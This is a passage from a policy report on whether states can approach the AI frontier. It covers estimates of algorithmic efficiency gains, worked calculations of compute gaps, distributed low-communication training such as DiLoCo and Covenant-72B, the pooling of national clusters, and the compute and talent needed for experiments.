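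*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, with individual lines ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic objected that two models known to be inefficient, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Excluding them lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. The critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall for one score over the following year, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the likely speed.

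Experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with typical public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data alone cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer model designs alone cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, studied a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as fast as possible on eight H100s. With the data held constant, efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year.

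A different approach tracks the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a science test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that this price fell 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This is only indirect evidence about training because it measures inference.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
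|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests on one scale | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute for each score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small pretraining experiments | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach, 2026 | Contest at GPT-2's size, fixed data | 1.6× | — |
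| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026 | Price of running open models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

Scher's range is for an overall judgement of 20-fold that also draws on other studies. Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the noise in their experiments, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger.

The low and high figures partly measure different things. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the working figure for today's frontier runs, and included no reinforcement learning. Scher's data include models trained with reinforcement learning or on other models' answers. Both methods can raise scores a lot with little compute.

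Data from published models also have two serious weaknesses. Leading developers seldom disclose their training compute, so analysts estimate it, and small errors can produce absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with an estimated fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies the compute needed falls 240-million-fold a year. Many estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that dropping this assumption could make the rate in one of Ho's papers up to nine times slower.

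The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but the limit for mathematics kept rising. A study based on mathematics scores will therefore find much faster progress than one based on broader tests.

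For a state trying to catch up, a reasonable cautious estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A tenfold fall is plausible if the state can use every method available to followers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, but takes it from a 2024 study.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Much of the past improvement may have gone to developers with a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other researchers' estimates for the rest still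 left the total below 100-fold.

They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time, while the transformer, which replaced it, processes many at once. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

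Better rules for dividing compute between parameters and data contributed a 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the two changes whose benefits grow with compute. A developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold over the same period, or 1.3-fold a year.

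The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM trend has to be extended about 100,000-fold to reach 2023 levels. The experiments also left out changes in training data.

Better methods may have helped a university group with a few chips only slightly more than better hardware did. National clusters benefit more. Switzerland's Apertus was trained with about 500 times as much compute as the 2023 level in the study, so its developers already get nearly all the benefit of the transformer.

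States may not see these gains repeated. Gundlach and colleagues show that, as training compute grows, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. If much of the historical rate came from putting more compute into a few good designs, a state that never enlarges its training runs should expect slower progress.

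Judging by the national models, progress without more compute still seems to have been fairly fast. An improvement of 1.6-fold a year would have let Motif 3 match Falcon 180B with a quarter of the compute after three years, but Motif 3 did far better than that. The comparison leaves out Motif's reinforcement learning, and it overstates the rate if Falcon was inefficient for its time. Even so, 1.6-fold a year looks too low for a competent national team.

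### The access effect and the performance effect

Better methods help small and large developers at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers can reach levels no one has reached before.

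The access effect can be strong. The cost of training a model to identify 93 per cent of the pictures in a standard image-recognition test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, partly because hardware became cheaper.

Pilz and colleagues describe a large investor, a medium-sized developer and an individual. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches a new capability first, the medium-sized developer later and the individual later still. By the time the other two reach it, the large investor has moved on to something better. If budgets stay constant, this order never changes. In practice, the largest investors have also increased their spending fastest, which widens their lead.

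A smaller developer can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a useful advantage. General-purpose models have not reached a ceiling on most difficult work.

### A state 200 times short of the frontier

Suppose that the largest training runs use 10²⁷ FLOP and a state can manage 5 × 10²⁴, a 200th as much. This is about what the UAE's K2-V2 took. If efficiency triples every year and the state keeps the same hardware, it can match the ability of today's frontier models after t years, where

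3^t = 200, so t = ln 200 / ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years.

If the state also doubles its compute every year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the wait is

t = ln 200 / ln 6 ≈ 3.0 years.

Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar of AI hardware grows by 35% a year. At that rate, doubling compute every year requires raising the hardware budget by about half each year.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it will be 125 times today's level after three years and about 2,300 times after 4.8 years. At three years, the state that doubled its compute annually will have reached today's frontier, but it will have 3,000 times less compute than the new frontier requires. At 4.8 years, the state that kept its old hardware will have over 450,000 times less. Efficiency gains do not narrow these gaps in compute, and the leading developers benefit from them too.

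The same calculation gives the state's lag in years. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, so a 200-fold gap is about two years of progress. The state would take three years to match today's best models if it doubled its compute every year, and almost five if it added none. Its lag behind the frontier would by then have grown to the same three or almost five years. To stay two years behind, it would have to increase the compute used in its training runs fivefold every year.

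Changing the efficiency rate alters the wait a great deal. The table assumes that the leaders improve at the same rate as the state.

| Efficiency gain per year | Wait on fixed hardware | Wait if compute doubles yearly | Compute gap at the end of the shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 11.3 years | 4.6 years | 13,000× |
| 3× | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 3,000× |
| 10× | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1,000× |
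| 20× | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 750× |

Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, a state that doubles its compute annually ends up further behind the frontier in compute than it started. Slower growth at the frontier would help it more. If the largest runs only doubled each year, the gap would stay at 200-fold. Such a slowdown is quite possible, since informal estimates suggest that the largest runs of 2026 have already fallen behind the trend of fivefold growth a year, and 4.8 more years of that trend would mean a single run of more than 10³⁰ FLOP.

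### Distillation and secret methods

A follower has an important advantage over the leaders in that it can learn from their models through distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. It concludes that only distillation clearly favours the company with less compute, and that distillation probably reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

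If the state doubles its compute every year, a fivefold saving would reduce its initial gap from 200-fold to 40-fold and its wait from 3.0 years to about 2.1. But it could not count on another fivefold saving every year. A distilled model usually performs worse than its teacher, and a small one can perform much worse. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

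Distillation also distorts estimates of progress, because analysts normally count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train its teacher. A state could achieve the measured reduction in compute only while someone else was training better models and letting the state use them. If leading developers kept their best models to themselves, the state's progress would slow.

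Secret methods have the opposite effect, because they help the leaders and may never reach the state. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Such methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and independent rediscovery. If secrecy let the leaders improve fourfold a year while the state improved threefold, it would multiply the state's disadvantage by about 2.4 over three years.

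But secrecy has often not lasted. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A follower that knows something is possible avoids many failed experiments, though it must still run some of its own and then train the model.

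### Past capability and relative position

For safety, whether a state can reach a given capability often matters more than how it ranks against other states. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after better models appeared. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) adds that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few. Once one developer has trained a dangerous model, copies could therefore spread to people who could never have trained it.

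The delay in the worked example also gives others time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect that the largest developers will usually be the first to discover dangerous abilities, and suggest that these developers use their stronger models to build defences. In cybersecurity, for instance, they could find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This is less reassuring in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

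Governments will often get much less than three to five years of warning. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, so a state can usually download a model with a given ability long before it could train one. The rate at which the required compute falls therefore matters most for abilities that developers refuse to release. Some specialised models also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a single H100 could supply in three days at 40 per cent utilisation.

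How much a model behind the frontier adds to national power depends on what the state wants to do with it. A model that translates official documents well enough remains useful when better ones exist, and training it at home reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. A model's quality relative to its rivals matters much more when they compete directly. In financial trading, a firm with a slightly better model can take most of the profit, and a cyber defence that would have stopped last year's attackers may fail against this year's.

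AI research may be the most important contest of this kind. Leading developers already use their best models to speed up their own work. Epoch AI expects this benefit to grow over the next few years, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

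## Training one model across separate national clusters

A state that cannot fill one very large data centre could combine its machines with those of other states. The links between countries are too slow for ordinary training, but since 2023 researchers have developed methods that let distant sites train a model together while rarely exchanging updates. Developers have used these methods to pretrain models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet. Distance is becoming a smaller obstacle, but a pool of typical national clusters would still have too few chips to stay near the frontier for long.

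### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo*. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, usually for between 30 and 500 steps, on its own fast network.
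3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its total change for the round.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model, and every site copies the result.

If k sites start from parameters θ and site i ends with θᵢ, the average change is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ).

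The simplest outer optimiser sets the new parameters to θ − Δ. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease, Δ, is 0.08, so the new value is 0.92. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging worked poorly. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds may end up below 0.92.

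Sites training a model together can greatly reduce the traffic between them by exchanging gradients less often and at lower precision. At 16 bits per gradient, a 70-billion-parameter model's gradients take up 140 gigabytes, which takes 112 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit link. A training step on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer took about 5.8 seconds, so sites that exchanged gradients after every step would be training only 5 per cent of the time. Exchanging them once every 100 steps raises that share to 84 per cent. Also cutting each gradient to 4 bits shortens the transfer to 28 seconds and raises the share to 95 per cent. Together, the two changes reduce traffic to a four-hundredth of the original.

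Another approach still exchanges data at every step, but much less of it. *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sends only the most important part of each update and saves the rest for later steps.

### How good the resulting models are

The first DiLoCo experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. With eight sites exchanging model updates every 500 steps, a 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and compute. Douillard and colleagues found that perplexity was 2.9 per cent higher when sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

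*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how the result changes with model size. The DiLoCo runs exchanged weight changes every 30 steps, and each method's settings were tuned separately. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's prediction error was than that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

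| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would beat ordinary training above a few billion parameters, and runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed this.

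Part of that advantage comes from the outer optimiser itself, since a single copy trained with it also beat ordinary training, by 0.4 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters. A developer with one big site could use the same method, so the fair penalty for eight copies at that size is about 1.5 per cent. Even this small difference matters, because reducing error in large models takes a lot of extra compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5.

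Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets each site train continuously without waiting for the others. Each site sends the model in 24 pieces, one per step, to a central program that combines whatever has arrived. In the comparison that used the most compute, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens at eight simulated sites averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests and 58.8 per cent on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training.

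For a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight data centres with one-second steps, ordinary training needs links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, while the new method needs 0.84. These numbers come from a simulation and include compression to 4 bits, which raised prediction error by 0.09 per cent in a test on a smaller model. Compression to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

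There is therefore good evidence that quality holds up for small models. But the trillion-token comparison used only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a thirty-thousandth of the working figure for a frontier run, and nobody has published a comparable test anywhere near frontier scale.

### Runs between distant sites

Developers have also trained larger models over real long-distance links, usually without an ordinary run for comparison. The table lists three pretraining runs, with compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column uses the same yearly frontier figures as the comparison of national models.

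| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Share of frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 × 10²² | 0.16% |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.05% |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days on up to 112 H100s, which 30 contributors supplied from three continents. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that servers trained separately for 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged their changes to the model. Each exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread worldwide. Compute utilisation fell from 43 per cent with no exchange to 36 per cent with worldwide exchange. That is only slightly below the 38 to 43 per cent that *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025),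 a survey, gives for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s.

INTELLECT-1 scored slightly higher than Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and lower than the 13-billion-parameter version. All three models were trained on a trillion tokens. A 10-billion-parameter model like INTELLECT-1 might be expected to score between the two Llama models, so the distance between its training sites does not seem to have done much harm.

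Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when its developers published it in March 2026. Anyone with eight B200s could join, and a program checked that each participant's update improved the model's predictions before accepting it. About 17 participants contributed to a typical round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

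Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which cut the update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each participant also kept a record of what it had not sent and added part of it to later updates, which probably explains why 2 bits were enough. With 20 participants, each had to download about 37 gigabytes from the others. The paper gives the download limit as 500 megabits per second, at which this would take ten minutes. The unit was probably megabytes, in which case the run needed links of about 4 gigabits per second. A national computing centre could easily provide that speed, but most home connections are slower.

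Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent, though it did better on several tests of common sense. Covenant-72B's developers acknowledge that such comparisons are loose because the models' training data differ. In the same tests, a version of Consilience, whose developers used DeMo, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about what random guessing would achieve.

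Google has shown that the method also works between large companies' data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. The research paper is more cautious, calling the comparison somewhat contrived because a company planning an ordinary run between regions would have arranged faster links.

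Prime Intellect has also spread reinforcement learning over long distances. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), it post-trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a worldwide network that anyone could join. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating servers and reports that generating attempts at problems took four times as much compute as updating the model. But Prime Intellect started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was already trained, so the project provides no evidence about pretraining.

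None of these runs comes close to the frontier. Covenant-72B used one two-thousandth of the compute in the working figure for 2026, and less than any of the ten national models compared earlier.

### How far it could scale

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralised training projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. But compute grew more slowly between two recent runs, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, rising eightfold in 16 months. That is a little under fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

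Epoch AI expects finding enough chips to be a bigger problem than bandwidth. At its peak, the largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much invested in hardware as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could supply 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Governments are better placed than volunteers because they already own chips. The largest active volunteer network that Epoch AI found delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. One national cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation delivers more than four times as much.

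Instead of exchanging gradients infrequently, distant sites could use fast private cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP across 23 American sites with a combined 10 gigawatts of power. The sites would exchange gradients after every step, about every five seconds, and each exchange would have to finish in a quarter of a second. A model with 72 trillion parameters would need links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The 4,800 kilometres of fibre and the switches would still cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

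That percentage would be much higher for small clusters, because digging a trench costs the same however many chips it connects. Laying 3,000 kilometres of cable costs about $160 million at Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre. Five clusters of 10,000 H100s each would cost around $1.6 billion including their buildings, so the cable would add about 10% to the cost. States with small clusters therefore have more reason to train over existing lines using DiLoCo.

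The richest developers can use the same methods. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Long-distance training may therefore increase the scale of frontier training as well as help states approach it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that a single large data centre is easy to detect, so splitting training across distant sites would also make monitoring harder.

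### Pooling five clusters of 10,000 chips

Suppose five states each have 10,000 H100s and commit all of them to one model for 90 days. Two losses reduce the total. Exchanging updates takes perhaps 5 per cent of the time, as it did for Covenant-72B. Training five copies also makes less progress per operation than training one. If the penalty grows smoothly between one copy and eight, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 for eight copies becomes

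1.5^(ln 5 / ln 8) ≈ 1.37 for five.

The pool would therefore produce a model about as good as one site could with 1/1.37, or 73 per cent, of the compute.

| | 16-bit (FLOP) | 8-bit (FLOP) | Share of a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 3–6% |
| Five clusters, no losses | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15–31% |
| Five clusters, after both losses | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 11–21% |
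| The same at 20% utilisation | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5–11% |

In the best case, the pool barely comes within a factor of five of the frontier, which no single cluster of this size could do. At the utilisation that Alps averaged over 90 days, the pool falls well short. The penalty for five copies may be too high, since it shrinks as models grow and Google DeepMind found almost no penalty at 5 billion parameters. Without the penalty, the best case would rise to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

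Bandwidth would be manageable. If the sites trained a 400-billion-parameter model with five-second steps and exchanged 4-bit changes every 100 steps, each site would need about 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of the Swiss centre's external connection. Exchanging 16-bit gradients after every step would need 400 times as much.

After losses, each state can use about three and a half times the compute of its own cluster. At fivefold annual growth, the frontier grows by that factor in nine months. So if the partners stopped buying chips, a year's delay in signing the agreement would more than cancel the gain from pooling. Matching a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 34 such clusters even in 8-bit arithmetic, if the penalty keeps growing at the same rate beyond the eight copies that Charles and colleagues tested.

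The method may be more useful inside one country. South Korea's government expects to have slightly more GPUs across several sites in 2027 than the hypothetical pool contains, and it could assign them all without negotiating with another state.

### Hardware, schedules and control of the weights

*Agora* (2026) lists three things that ordinary large-scale training assumes: fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. A group of states would have these within each site but not between sites.

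DiLoCo needs matching chips within each site, but different sites can use different chips. This suits Europe, where Alps and JUPITER use Nvidia chips and LUMI uses AMD's. In the original version, every site waits for the slowest. Google DeepMind tested its newer method on two generations of its own chips. The slowest group was 18 per cent behind the fastest even before the researchers added further delays. When every group waited for the others, the system did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Letting the central program proceed after a short wait raised this to 100 per cent with similar test scores. Removing the short wait cut the average score on image tests from about 37 to 26 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they come from a 2-billion-parameter model trained on one company's chips and software. Training one model across Nvidia and AMD machines would be a harder engineering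 job.

DiLoCo requires each site to have enough memory to hold the whole model, which a national cluster has. For much smaller contributors, *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a way to train mixture-of-experts models on separate servers with far less memory per chip. The largest model in the paper has 9 billion parameters.

Schedules may be harder to reconcile than hardware. No developer in the published national records has had a whole public machine for 90 days, and a pool would need five of them at the same time. If one partner withdrew, the pool would lose a fifth of its chips. INTELLECT-1's training usually continued when servers left one at a time, but when 4 of 12 left together, its developers went back to a saved copy.

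States could help train a shared model by lending their clusters when their own scientists were not using them. Google DeepMind started a training run with four groups of chips and added four more for part of it, as if borrowing machines at night. Training finished in three-quarters of the usual time with no clear loss of quality. With part-time contributions, however, the total compute would be well below that in the table.

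The partners would also have to agree on who controls the model. With DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the weights at the end of each round, so any partner could leave with the latest version and continue alone. A small state might welcome this because nobody could cut off its access. A state contributing most of the chips might object, especially if the model had dangerous abilities. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes training in which participants never assemble the full weights in one place. That would prevent a partner from leaving with the model, but each state would depend on the others to run it. The largest model the paper cites from a public run that split layers between participants had 7.5 billion parameters.

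Training data is less of a problem. The sites exchange only changes to the parameters, so a state could keep its national archives on its own cluster. In the 2023 experiments, giving each site a different kind of text made little difference to the final result.

Companies and volunteers supplied the machines for all the long-distance runs described here, and none linked public supercomputers from several states. EuroHPC would be a natural place to try this, since its machines already have common access rules. A run of a few weeks on two of them would be a good test of whether states can share schedules and software, which cannot be tested within one company.

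## Talent, data and research experience

Owning enough chips does not ensure that a state can train a good model. Chips were not scarce in India's programme, which left more than three-quarters of its national pool idle, but they were in South Korea's, where SK Telecom collected twice as much text for A.X K2 as it had the compute to use. A state may also lack experienced researchers, suitable data, or computing time for the experiments that come before a final training run.

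### Compute for experiments

Developers rarely know in advance which design or mix of data will work best in a large model. They try ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, and only then commit to the final run, which produces the model they release. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called such experiments essential before a long and costly run, according to Transformer.

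Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of three companies' research compute spending went to final training runs. They put it at 9.6 per cent of $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent of $216 million at China's Z.ai and 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax, another Chinese company. Experiments therefore took most of the money at the two small companies as well as at the very large one.

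The shares are rough. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from press reports on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. It also had to guess the size of the GPT-4.5 run, at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and the largest run in that range is 4.6 times the smallest. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

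A follower should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share of compute spent on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. The logged pretraining runs for Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 took about 22 per cent of the project's GPU-hours. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, took between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of research compute, depending on the component and the stage of training. A state should probably expect to spend at least three-quarters of its compute on work other than the final run.

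The 90-day runs used to estimate national capacity are therefore realistic only if the developer also has the cluster for the rest of the year. Ninety days is about a quarter of the year, slightly more than MiniMax's share for final runs. At OpenAI's share, the final run would get only 35 days. In that time, 10,000 H100s would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 6.2 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. Coming within a factor of five of today's frontier would take about 35,000 H100s for a year at MiniMax's share, or about 83,000 at OpenAI's.

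National supercomputers are better suited to the experiments behind a model than to its final training run. For Moshi's main model, 60 per cent of the post-training compute went to runs that each used less than one GPU-year. One GPU-year is 8,760 GPU-hours, which is less than a first-time user can receive on Britain's Isambard-AI.

### Similar compute, different results

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's superintelligence laboratory used about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though the ranges overlap widely. Leicht (2026) judges in *The Moonshot* that Anthropic had the leading model in June 2026, while Meta's laboratory was still struggling with internal conflict. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta fell behind partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If they are right, even very high pay does not fix this shortage quickly,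 since Meta had reportedly offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars each.

xAI is the best evidence that money can buy scale. The company was two years old when it released Grok 4, the largest training run on public record. But Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. It had the least compute of the five developers Epoch AI compared, so such a large run may have left it less for experiments. By mid-2026 it was renting its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

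Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly as many as Meta's laboratory used, yet Moonshot's best model is only about three months behind the frontier. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips pushes companies to try risky ideas that save compute, such as DeepSeek's method of scoring each attempt at a problem against the average. A failed idea costs more at a company whose runs are many times larger. But richer companies can test more ideas at scale, and Chinese companies may have had help from American models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

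The start-up Motif, which left South Korea's national contest in August, is the most encouraging example for states. Its model beat those of the three surviving teams by at least 10 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). But Motif was part of a consortium of 17 institutions, according to Digital Today's *Motif consortium to build 'independent AI foundation model' with different design*. Moreh, Motif's former parent company, was to tune the GPU cluster, and three universities were to help with multimodal work. Motif therefore began with access to engineers who already knew how to run large clusters.

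None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of talent. Good researchers attract investors, whose money buys chips, and the chips attract more researchers. The companies also differ in their data, their management and how much they learn from rivals' models. Small developers that fail get little attention, so DeepSeek and Motif may make success with few chips look more common than it is.

### Recruiting experienced researchers

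Abecassis and colleagues argue that many leading researchers could be drawn to a project outside the United States and China. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than those two. This is weak evidence about recruitment because it counts a Canadian who has spent a decade at Google in California. Citations also measure academic influence rather than recent experience training a frontier model.

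Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts more weight on that experience. He wants a new laboratory to hire mostly from the leading ones, because their former employees bring unpublished methods. He expects such hiring to become less effective as laboratories restrict what each employee knows and do more of their research with AI agents.

His plan for a new frontier laboratory has seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, at a cost of $65 billion over four years. The technical staff would cost about $3.3 million a year each, because the laboratory would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. His figure of $10 billion for the senior researchers looks too high, since 150 people at the $5 million to $8 million a year he proposes would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years.

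South Korea offered much less. Kan and colleagues report that the government offered each team in its contest about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, and only Upstage accepted. That sum would pay one of Leicht's technical staff for five months. The low take-up is therefore weak evidence of whether a serious offer would attract people to Seoul.

Followers can hire more cheaply than Leicht assumes. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai $72 million in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI. Each spent two and a half to three times as much on research compute as on staff. But these companies recruit in China, which has many experienced AI engineers, and neither leads the frontier.

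AI agents now do much of the coding at leading laboratories, and a new project would have to rent them from its competitors. Leicht budgets $3 billion for this and notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival ones. Access can also disappear suddenly. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, including for customers in allied countries.

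### National archives and training tasks

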